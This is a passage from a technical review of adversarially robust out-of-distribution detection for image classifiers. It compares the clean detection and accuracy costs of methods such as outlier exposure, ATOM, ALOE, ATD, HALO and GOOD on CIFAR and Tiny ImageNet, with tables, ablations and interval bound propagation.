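The results with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set suggest the same conclusion. Outlier exposure again scores 99.98% on Tiny ImageNet, but only 86.1% on textures, 80.6% on scenes and 73.6% on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet shows ordinary objects and animals, as CIFAR-100 does, so it should be harder than textures to distinguish from CIFAR-100 by content.

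A small perturbation can erase such traces, so robust training discourages a network from using them. HALO therefore loses an advantage that outlier exposure has only on outliers from a familiar source. Without Tiny ImageNet, HALO's average loss falls from 5.4 to 4.7 points. ALOE's stays at about 20, so the shared source does not explain the large losses of the older methods.

How the test outliers are processed can turn a gain into a loss. Meinke and colleagues tested their retrained CIFAR-10 models on two versions of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. One contains small crops of the photographs, and the other contains whole photographs shrunk to the same size.

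| Model | Clean AUROC, cropped | Clean AUROC, shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| ATOM | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| ACET | 89.2 | 100.0 |

ATOM loses 21.4 points on the crops but gains 2.6 on the shrunken photographs, so whether it appears to have a cost depends on which version a paper uses.

### OpenImages and 80 Million Tiny Images

The auxiliary outliers affect the reference model as well as the robust detector. Many early experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators later withdrew because of offensive labels. Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages for their main results but repeated the experiments with Tiny Images.

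The table compares the two sources for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with clean AUROC in the last three columns. GOOD is the detector that trains on a proven upper bound on confidence, and the table shows the version with the higher clean AUROC.

| Auxiliary outliers | Model | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | OE | 94.9 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| OpenImages | GOOD | 87.4 | 76.7 | 90.8 | 97.4 |
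| Tiny Images | OE | 95.5 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Tiny Images | GOOD | 90.1 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 93.3 |

When CIFAR-100 provides the test outliers, outlier exposure with OpenImages barely improves on the plain classifier's 90.0%, while outlier exposure with Tiny Images gains six points. The pattern is similar when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 provides the test outliers. The plain classifier then scores 77.7%, compared with 77.4% for outlier exposure with OpenImages and 83.9% with Tiny Images.

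One explanation is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. The network then cannot use traces of image processing to separate the auxiliary outliers from the training classes, so it has to learn from the content of the images. The collection also contains many pictures of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-100, which makes CIFAR-100 more familiar to the network at test time. Both effects probably contribute, but these experiments do not separate them.

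A robust detector that scored 90% on CIFAR-100 would therefore appear to lose one point against a reference model that used OpenImages and six against one that used Tiny Images. In practice, the robust detector also changes with the source. When GOOD uses Tiny Images instead of OpenImages, its loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 14.4 points to 8.9, its loss on classrooms rises from 2.6 to 6.2, and its loss of accuracy falls from 7.5 to 5.4. Part of every loss comes from GOOD using a different network from the OE model, but that doesn't explain why the losses change with the source.

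Other papers use different sources. For example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ATD on food photographs, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues used TIN597. So two papers' clean costs may not be comparable even if they test on the same outliers.

### What an average AUROC leaves out

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report a clean AUROC of 94.3% for ATD on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight outlier sets. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report an average of 88.0% over six sets. Most of this gap comes from the choice of outlier sets.

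The eight-set average leaves out CIFAR-100, on which Azizmalayeri and colleagues separately report 82.0%. The two papers have four outlier sets in common:

| Outliers | ATD, original paper | ATD, retrained by Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| Scenes | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Average of the four | 90.3 | 87.9 |

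On these four sets the gap shrinks from 6.3 points to about 2.5. The original ATD also used a feature extractor trained on extra images, which the retrained version did not. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues allowed the extra images, ATD averaged 91.0% on the same four sets, slightly above the original result. The two papers' results for ATD are therefore close, despite the larger gap between their headline figures.

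With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, the average is even less informative. ATD's published average AUROC is 87.7%, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 57.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured 56.5% for ATD on CIFAR-10. OpenGAN scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10 in the original experiments, so ATD scored 35 points lower than OpenGAN on this near set, compared with eight points lower on average.

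A few easy test sets can also raise a detector's average score. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ALOE scores above 98% on two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN, and between 75% and 85% on the other six. Leaving out LSUN and iSUN lowers its average from 84.3% to 79.6%.

One of the eight sets consists of bird photographs, which do not fit the usual definition of an outlier because "bird" is one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. ATD separates these photographs from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93.6%, which is better than its result on CIFAR-100. It must be using differences in style or in the kind of bird. The result counts as good clean detection in the average, although a user might prefer a detector that accepts pictures of birds.

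### Conflicting evaluations of ATOM

The published results for ATOM vary far more from paper to paper than those for ATD. The table shows evaluations with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, starting with the original ATOM paper by Chen and colleagues. Each AUROC is an average over that paper's own outlier sets.

| Evaluation | Test outliers | Attack budget | Clean AUROC | AUROC, outliers attacked |
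|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six far sets | 8/255 | 93.1 | 88.0 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Eight sets | 8/255 | 92.5 | 72.8 |
| Meinke and colleagues, published model | One near, three far | 0.01 | 88.5 | 6.2 |
| Meinke and colleagues, retrained | One near, three far | 0.01 | 90.9 | 68.4 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, retrained | Two near, three far | 8/255 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

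The choice of test outliers explains some of the range in clean AUROC. When Meinke and colleagues tested the published model, it scored 64.3% on CIFAR-10 but at least 93.6% on each of the three far sets. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured a similar 62.0% on CIFAR-10. The high average in the original paper covered only far outliers, so it did not reveal this weakness.

The two evaluations still differ on far outliers. On house numbers, the published model scored 93.6%, while the version retrained by Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored 80.5%. The retrained version also scored 47.1% on Tiny ImageNet, worse than guessing, even though its auxiliary outliers came from the same source. Outlier exposure was almost perfect on that set. This looks like a failed training run, and Meinke and colleagues had also found ATOM's training inconsistent.

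The apparent clean detection cost depends heavily on the paper. Compared with the outlier exposure model in the same experiments, ATOM gains 5.0 points in the original paper, loses 1.4 when retrained by Meinke and colleagues, and loses 21.9 when retrained by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. The last loss falls to 14.1 points without Tiny ImageNet. The estimate from Meinke and colleagues is the most useful, because their ATOM model achieved real robustness and the comparison used the same network and auxiliary outliers.

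A weak test can easily exaggerate robustness. Under the stronger attacks of Meinke and colleagues, the published ATOM model averaged 6.2%, compared with 88.0% in the original paper, even though these attacks had a budget about a third as large.

The published ACET model for CIFAR-100 also failed. Its AUROC under attack was 59.5% in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but at most 2.1% on each of the four sets in the new tests. These two models had lost almost no accuracy, so it had seemed that a CIFAR-100 model could be made robust with little loss of accuracy. They don't support that conclusion, because the new tests showed that they weren't robust.

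A lower figure sometimes reflects a harder test rather than an error in the original paper. ALOE reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 when its creators attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs with a budget of 1/255. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested it at 8/255, its AUROC was 28.7% with confidence as the detection score.

### The same loss in AUROC and FPR95

A moderate drop in AUROC can mean a severe drop in detection performance at the threshold a system uses. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report FPR95 for their CIFAR-10 models. They label outliers as positive, so their FPR95 appears to measure false alarms on in-distribution images.

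| Outliers | AUROC, OE | AUROC, HALO | FPR95, OE | FPR95, HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 36.9 | 57.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| House numbers | 99.7 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Textures | 96.6 | 96.1 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| Scenes | 93.2 | 89.7 | 28.1 | 42.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.4 | 92.3 | 2.4 | 43.0 |
| Average | 96.6 | 91.1 | 14.4 | 35.8 |

On average, HALO loses 5.4 points of AUROC, but its FPR95 is 21 points higher. At the threshold that catches 95% of handwritten digits, it wrongly flags 43% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.4% for outlier exposure.

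The loss of AUROC is about seven points on both CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, yet FPR95 rises by 20 points on the first and 41 on the second. A simple model explains most of this difference. Suppose the scores of in-distribution images and outliers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right) \qquad\quad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

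where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Both definitions of FPR95 give the same value in this model.

If AUROC falls from 99.4% to 92.3%, as on handwritten digits, the model predicts that FPR95 rises from 3% to 35%. If it falls from 90.6% to 83.4%, as on CIFAR-100, the predicted rise is from 41% to 61%. These predictions are fairly close to the measured values. A seven-point loss of AUROC therefore raises FPR95 more if the reference detector was nearly perfect, as it usually is on far outliers.

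Which detector is better can also depend on the metric. On textures, HALO is slightly worse than outlier exposure by AUROC but slightly better by FPR95. Differences this small may be due to chance.

A third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, falls on handwritten digits from 97.3% with outlier exposure to 65.7% with HALO. But this metric depends on the ratio of outliers to in-distribution images, and the test sets differ in size, so drops are hard to compare across sets.

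AUROC can also make robustness look more useful than it is in practice. Meinke and colleagues measured FPR95, the share of outliers that a detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Their retrained ATOM model for CIFAR-100 had an attacked AUROC between 50% and 81% on the four sets, but it still accepted between 86% and nearly 100% of attacked outliers at that threshold. The model had lost nine points of accuracy, and its robustness would barely help at that threshold.

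### Traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The classifier's task affects the cost as much as the outliers do. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used textures as outliers for four tasks, including the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of road sign photographs. Keeping the outliers fixed makes the effect of the task easier to see. The table shows the change in clean AUROC relative to an outlier exposure model for the three tasks on which they tested one.

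| In-distribution set | OE | TRADES | ALOE | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.8 | −5.0 | −7.3 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.6 | −22.9 | −20.0 | −6.7 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1 | −26.8 | −23.0 | −17.3 | −6.3 |

Every method has its smallest loss on traffic signs and its largest on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs, at least, strong robustness came with no loss of clean detection. HALO has a clean AUROC of 99.75%, compared with 98.76% for outlier exposure, and still has an AUROC of 94.3% when the attacker perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs by up to 8/255.

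A likely reason is that people design road signs to be easy to recognise, with simple shapes and strong colours. A small perturbation cannot change these features, so a network can ignore fragile features and still recognise the signs. This fits the theoretical model of Tsipras and colleagues.

However, textures are an easy test for a traffic sign detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used them to simulate conditions such as fog hiding the road markings, but a close-up of a texture does not look like a foggy road. They did not test near outliers, such as foreign signs that belong to none of the classes. They did not report clean accuracy for this task, so the experiment shows only that the clean detection cost can disappear for one kind of outlier.

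#### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, HALO's AUROC averages 10.3 points below that of outlier exposure over five outlier sets, compared with 5.1 points below on the corresponding five sets for CIFAR-10. The largest gaps with CIFAR-100 are 19.3 points on Tiny ImageNet, where the shared source favours outlier exposure, and 17.9 points on house numbers. The gap on the near set, CIFAR-10, is only 5.5 points, but both methods do poorly there, with AUROCs of 68.2% for HALO and 73.6% for outlier exposure.

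Clean accuracy also drops more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. HALO classifies 60.5% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.4% for the plain network of Meinke and colleagues. This gap of about 17 points is only a rough figure, as is the 11-point gap on CIFAR-10. HALO is also less robust on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC is between 24% and 34% when the attacker perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, and no method in the comparison exceeds the 50% expected from guessing.

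#### Tiny ImageNet

ATD's clean AUROC on Tiny ImageNet differs by more than 30 points between the two papers that test it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report 88.3%, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues report five results that average 57.4%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used training settings similar to those of their CIFAR experiments, where the budget was 8/255, and tested on seven outlier sets that did not include CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a smaller budget of 2/255, but shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and included both CIFAR sets, on which ATD scored 46.9% and 50.9%, no better than guessing.

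HALO averaged 66.3% in the second group's experiments, better than ATD but only slightly better than TRADES (64.7%). Training on outliers therefore helped much less than it did on CIFAR-10.

Neither paper gives a usable figure for the clean cost on Tiny ImageNet. Lyons Keenan and colleagues include no non-robust model for this task, and the only one that Azizmalayeri and colleagues include is a vision transformer, which is a different type of network. A robust detector's low AUROC could therefore mean that robustness greatly reduces AUROC on this task, or that the task is hard for any small network.

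#### The number of classes

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have more classes than CIFAR-10, which might explain the weaker results. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by training HALO on the first 25, 50 or 75 classes of CIFAR-100 and comparing the results with those for all 100.

| Classes | Clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 | Average clean AUROC, five sets | Average AUROC, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
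| 25 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 35.9 |
| 50 | 69.6 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| 75 | 68.8 | 77.8 | 32.0 |
| 100 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 30.3 |

Going from 25 classes to 100 lowers average clean AUROC by only 2.4 points, and almost all of that drop occurs between 25 and 50 classes. Even with 25 classes, HALO is about eleven points below its average on the corresponding sets for CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that the number of classes alone does not explain the gap with CIFAR-10, and suggest dataset size or image diversity as other possible causes.

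The experiment does not rule out the amount of training data as an explanation. Removing classes from CIFAR-100 still leaves 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and reduces the total from 50,000 images to 12,500. Having fewer classes may have made the task easier while having fewer images made learning harder, and the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that HALO's clean AUROC changes little with the number of classes. They did not train outlier exposure on the reduced sets, so their results don't show whether HALO's clean cost also changes little.

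### What a report of costs needs to state

For two papers' clean costs to be comparable, each needs to give at least the following:

1. The in-distribution dataset, image size, network and training schedule.
2. Clean accuracy and clean AUROC for the robust detector, a plain classifier and an outlier exposure model, all with the same network and schedule.
3. The auxiliary outliers, and which test sets share a source with them.
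4. Clean AUROC on each outlier set separately, including at least one near set, and how the researchers cropped or resized the images.
5. The detection score, and FPR95 with a statement of which class is positive.
6. The budgets in training and testing, which side the attacker perturbs, and the AUROC under a strong attack on the detection score itself.
7. The number of training runs and how much the results vary between them.

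Meinke and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements, but their attacks are all outlier-only, and they repeated training for only some models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give detailed results for each outlier set under two-sided attacks at 8/255, but they include no plain classifier and omit clean accuracy for most of the methods they compare. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also list each set separately, but their non-robust models use different networks or detection methods from their robust ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from robust training.

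## Ablations that trace where the loss comes from

In detectors trained against two-sided attacks, most of the lost accuracy comes from attacking the labelled images, and adding outliers to the training recovers a little of it. Ablations show this by changing one ingredient of a method and keeping the rest. Comparisons between whole methods cannot isolate these effects because the methods differ in several ways at once.

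### Adding outliers to a robust classifier

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with simpler versions of itself. TRADES and HAT are robust classifiers trained without outliers, and HAT includes the helper term. HALO's outlier terms train the network to make uniform predictions on outliers and to keep those predictions stable under attack. The researchers set β, the weight on robustness, so that the models would have similar accuracy under attack. All figures are averages over three training runs with a budget of 8/255.

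| Trained on | Model | β | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean AUROC | AUROC, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 6 | 80.6 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | HALO without helper term | 6 | 83.4 | 47.1 | 90.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 3 | 83.6 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | HALO | 3 | 84.2 | 47.6 | 92.0 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 3 | 58.0 | 22.8 | 69.5 | 30.0 |
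| CIFAR-100 | HALO without helper term | 3 | 60.4 | 22.9 | 77.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 2.5 | 58.3 | 23.3 | 69.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | HALO | 2.5 | 60.5 | 22.8 | 77.2 | 30.1 |

TRADES and HALO without the helper term use the same β on each dataset, so they differ only in the outlier terms. On CIFAR-10, adding those terms raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and clean AUROC by 18.3 points, but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.9 points. Some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from that loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy rose by 2.4 points and clean AUROC by 7.7 with no change in accuracy under attack.

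TRADES is about 14 points less accurate than the plain network of Meinke and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and about 19 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. These gaps are approximate, but training on outliers cannot have caused them, because TRADES doesn't use any.

Compared with a robust classifier, the outlier terms improved both clean accuracy and clean detection. But on CIFAR-100, the AUROC under two-sided attack fell from 30.0% to 26.7%, though both values are far below random guessing.

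This ablation adds both outlier terms at once, so ordinary outlier exposure could account for most of the gain in clean AUROC, and attacking the outliers could even have reduced that gain. Separating the two effects requires a model trained on attacked labelled images and clean outliers, which the HALO experiments do not include.

### What the helper term adds

The helper term's effect is harder to isolate because β changes with it. On CIFAR-10, adding the term and halving β raised HALO's accuracy by 0.8 points and its clean AUROC by 1.8, with no loss of robustness. A lower β normally improves clean performance but reduces robustness, so the helper term probably prevented that reduction. On CIFAR-100, adding the term and lowering β from 3 to 2.5 barely changed clean accuracy and clean AUROC, but raised the AUROC under two-sided attack by about three points.

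The helper and outlier terms seem to recover some of the same lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the outlier terms add 2.8 points of accuracy without the helper term but only 0.6 with it.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried a helper term for outliers, which relaxes the requirement that predictions stay stable beyond the attack budget. It made the CIFAR-10 model worse on every measure. Clean AUROC fell by 1.2 points, accuracy under attack by 4.7 and AUROC under two-sided attack by 9.3. They suggest that the extra margin helps around outliers because test outliers often come from a different source than training outliers, whereas labelled test images closely resemble labelled training images.

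### Clean or attacked outliers

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the combination missing from the HALO ablation. They trained AOE models on attacked labelled images and clean outliers, and ALOE models on attacked versions of both. The table shows clean AUROC, averaged over eight outlier sets, for models trained with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Detection score | CIFAR-10, AOE | CIFAR-10, ALOE | CIFAR-100, AOE | CIFAR-100, ALOE |
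|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.0 | 84.3 | 56.6 | 70.1 |
| OpenMax | 79.7 | 86.9 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70.9 | 82.7 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 78.0 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 63.2 |

OpenMax adjusts the logits to allow for an unknown class. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The relative version subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole.

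ALOE has the higher clean AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons, so the drop in clean detection does not seem to come from attacking the outliers. The exception is the relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100, where ALOE is five points lower.

ALOE's gain over AOE on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from far outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report results for separate outlier sets, using the detection score that works best overall for each method (OpenMax for AOE and softmax confidence for ALOE). ALOE is 16.2 points ahead on handwritten digits, but only 0.6 points ahead on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet.

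ALOE's clean gain may also come partly from being less robust. With softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, AOE reaches 51.4% under two-sided attacks of 4/255 and ALOE only 37.3%, though the two are about equal at 8/255 (28.5% for AOE and 28.7% for ALOE). AOE also does better at 4/255 when the attacker perturbs only the outliers, even though only ALOE trains against such attacks.

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, the experiments with perturbations of up to 1/255 found that attacking the outliers as well as the labelled images during training improved robustness and left clean AUROC about the same. Weaker robustness therefore cannot explain why ALOE, which attacks both, did no worse on clean images in those experiments.

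### Robust features in ATD

ATD separates the classifier's features from the discriminator that detects outliers, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues could change one and keep the other. On CIFAR-10, the full method had an AUROC of 94.3% on clean data and 69.3% under two-sided attack. When they trained the discriminator without attacks but kept the robust classifier's features, clean AUROC was 94.7% and AUROC under two-sided attack was 51.1%. Training the discriminator on attacked data therefore reduced clean AUROC by only 0.4 points and raised AUROC under attack by 18.2 points.

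Replacing the robust classifier with a plain one had a much larger effect, lowering clean AUROC to 70.6% and AUROC under two-sided attack to 2.9%. This is likely because small perturbations can change a plain classifier's features so much that the features of attacked in-distribution images and attacked outliers overlap. The discriminator then has little to learn from during adversarial training, which also worsens its detection on clean images.

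ATD scores 2.8 points lower than the non-robust OpenGAN, and 2.4 points of that gap existed before any attacks on the discriminator. The switch to robust features may explain most of those 2.4 points, although OpenGAN's figure may be too high.

Two versions of ATD worked directly on images without a feature extractor, and one of them also attacked the generated images. Their clean AUROCs were 91.6% and 92.3%, and both were less robust than the full method. Robust features therefore improved clean detection in this ablation compared with no pretrained features.

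### Changing only the detection score

Some of the loss in clean AUROC can come from the detection score, which researchers can change without retraining the network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with seven detection scores on CIFAR-10. Average clean AUROC ranged from 83.2% with the relative Mahalanobis distance to 91.1% with generalised entropy, an entropy score that is more sensitive to small departures from certainty.

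Switching from softmax confidence to generalised entropy raised clean AUROC by 1.3 points from 89.9%, and also raised AUROC under every type of attack.

A detection score that works well on a plain network can work poorly on a robust one. In earlier work, relative Mahalanobis distance and simplified Hopfield energy beat softmax confidence on plain networks, but both did worse than softmax confidence with HALO. If an experiment uses only one score, part of the loss that seems to come from robust training may therefore be avoidable with a different score.

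### Sweeping HALO's weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also varied the weights in HALO's loss on CIFAR-10, one at a time, and averaged each setting over three runs.

- **Outlier weight η.** A higher value raised AUROC on clean and attacked images, but slightly reduced accuracy on both. The outlier terms as a whole raised accuracy in the ablation, so the first dose of outlier training seems to help the classifier and further emphasis on it does not.
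- **Robustness weight β.** A lower value raised clean accuracy and clean AUROC, but reduced accuracy under attack and the AUROC under two-sided attack.
- **Helper weight γ.** The results followed no steady trend, with the best accuracy and robust AUROC at the default of 0.5.

Raising the robustness weight β from 3 to 6 improved the AUROC when the attacker perturbed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, but lowered it when the attacker perturbed only one of the two. Models are most likely to face these one-sided attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute the decrease to the lower clean AUROC at β = 6, since an attack can push a detector that starts lower below its competitor with a smaller drop.

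Another ablation varied the robustness weights for labelled images and outliers separately. The best setting against attacks on labelled images beat the default by only 0.4 points of AUROC, and the best setting against attacks on outliers beat it by only 0.6. Very unequal weights made detection worse against both attacks. The default weights were therefore already close to the best ones for this loss.

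A sweep like this traces a curve of clean performance against robustness. It tells a user what they can get from one loss with one network, dataset and training schedule. To see what it says about an unavoidable loss, let F(r) be the highest clean AUROC that any detector could have while keeping a robust AUROC of at least r. If a trained detector has clean AUROC A and robust AUROC r, then

$$F(r) \ge A$$

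HALO averages 92.0% on clean images and 60.4% under two-sided attack. If a stronger attack would not lower the second figure, these results imply that F(60.4%) is at least 92.0%, but they set no upper limit on F. Without the helper term, HALO scored lower on both measures, so that version fell short of what was possible. Varying only its existing weights would not have shown how much a new term could add.

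Establishing an upper limit requires a proof about the data, like the one Tsipras and colleagues gave for their artificial distribution. Without such a proof, a smooth trade-off curve could reflect a fundamental conflict or a training method that could be improved.

### Do better classifiers detect outliers better?

Adversarial training might reduce clean detection because it reduces accuracy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added the helper term partly for this reason, citing work on open-set recognition, the task of classifying images from known classes and detecting images from new ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) trained three methods on some of the classes in several small image datasets and used the remaining classes, or classes from a related dataset, as outliers. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

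That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to tell apart from new digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects, so the datasets alone would produce a strong correlation. The ImageNet results are more informative because every model had the same task. Across different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for classes that did not. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both kinds of new class.

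Vaze and colleagues also changed the training directly, and found that longer training, stronger data augmentation and other standard improvements raised both accuracy and AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. They explain this through calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Better classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar image. However, calibration on the known classes does not limit a network's confidence on images outside them, so this argument makes the link between accuracy and detection plausible but does not prove it.

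#### Fifty-six training recipes for one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the link across training methods. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including adversarial training, and paired each with 21 detection scores. None of the networks had trained on outliers. The eight test sets ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

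Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below 76.2%, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall. The pattern appeared for both near and far outliers, but its strength depended on the detection score. Below 76.2%, AUROC rose steeply for softmax confidence and only modestly for some distance scores.

Most of the networks in the rising part are adversarially trained. The table shows those trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. They share an architecture and a dataset, and the network in the first row was trained the same way with the limit set to zero.

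| Training budget | Accuracy | Average clean AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8 | 87.3 | 48.4 |
| 1/255 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 53.0 |
| 2/255 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| 4/255 | 63.9 | 80.3 | 65.5 |
| 8/255 | 54.5 | 70.6 | 73.2 |

Accuracy and AUROC both fall at every step, by 21 and 18 points in total, respectively. This is strong evidence that attacking labelled images during training is enough to reduce clean detection when the network sees no outliers.

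With other training recipes, higher accuracy does not go with better detection. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised accuracy to 78.6%, but the network's average AUROC was 79.7%. The network trained adversarially at 4/255 had a slightly higher AUROC, even though its accuracy was almost 15 points lower. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which makes in-distribution images and outliers overlap more.

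#### From correlation to cause

Lower accuracy does reduce AUROC in one direct way, since many detectors give lower scores to in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong. If a is the accuracy, the overall AUROC is exactly

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where the two terms use only the correctly and only the incorrectly classified in-distribution images. Krumpl and colleagues found an average gap of about ten points between them. With that gap fixed, a 21-point fall in accuracy would lower AUROC by about two points. For softmax confidence, where the gap was 23 points, it would lower AUROC by about five. The measured fall was 18 points, so most of it must come from worse separation within the two groups. Adversarial training probably changes the features in a way that harms classification and detection at the same time.

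The HALO ablation also shows that training on outliers can restore much of a robust classifier's clean detection without restoring its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, HAT and HALO without the helper term have almost the same accuracy, 83.6% and 83.4%, but their clean AUROCs are 76.3% and 90.2%. On CIFAR-100, adding the helper term for outliers raised accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean AUROC by 1.5 points, so a change that improves accuracy may not improve detection.

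## Detectors that leave the classifier's accuracy intact

A detector can resist attacks on outliers without making the classifier less accurate, at least at modest levels of robustness. On CIFAR-10, ProoD, a detector by Meinke and colleagues, classifies 94.99% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.91% for outlier exposure, and has a proven limit on the effect of any attack within a set budget. ProoD's robustness is limited, so this result doesn't show whether a more robust detector could also preserve accuracy.

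None of the methods below trains the classifier on attacked in-distribution images, which caused most of the lost accuracy in the ablations.

### Interval bound propagation

ProoD builds on GOOD, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the attack in training with interval bound propagation. This method computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network, and the bounds hold for all perturbations within the budget, including the worst one, which PGD may miss.

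At the input, the limits for each pixel are its value minus ε and its value plus ε. Each layer turns the limits of the layer before it into new ones:

$$\overline{z}_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + W^{-}\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + b\big) \qquad\quad \underline{z}_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + W^{-}\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + b\big)$$

Here b is the layer's bias, W⁺ contains only its positive weights, and W⁻ contains only its negative ones. The sum is largest when positive weights multiply upper limits and negative weights multiply lower limits.

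Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.1. The first pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. The unit's upper limit is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and its lower limit is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The limits are always valid, but they can be much too wide because the calculation lets every unit reach its extreme independently of the others. For example, if two units both copy a pixel that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width can build up from layer to layer, so in a deep network the limits become too wide to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used a network for CIFAR-10 with only eight layers and no normalisation between them.

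At the output, GOOD computes an upper limit u_kl on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. These limits also bound the confidence on every perturbed version of the outlier:

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. In training, GOOD uses a simpler loss for each outlier, with u as the largest of the limits:

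$$\log\!\left(\frac{u^2}{2}+1\right)$$

The logarithm keeps this loss manageable early in training, when u can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss.

To compute the guaranteed AUROC, Bitterwolf and colleagues score each outlier with its confidence limit and each in-distribution image with its ordinary confidence. The true AUROC under the worst possible attack must then lie between two figures that researchers can measure:

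$$\text{guaranteed AUROC} \;\le\; \text{worst-case AUROC} \;\le\; \text{AUROC under a known attack}$$

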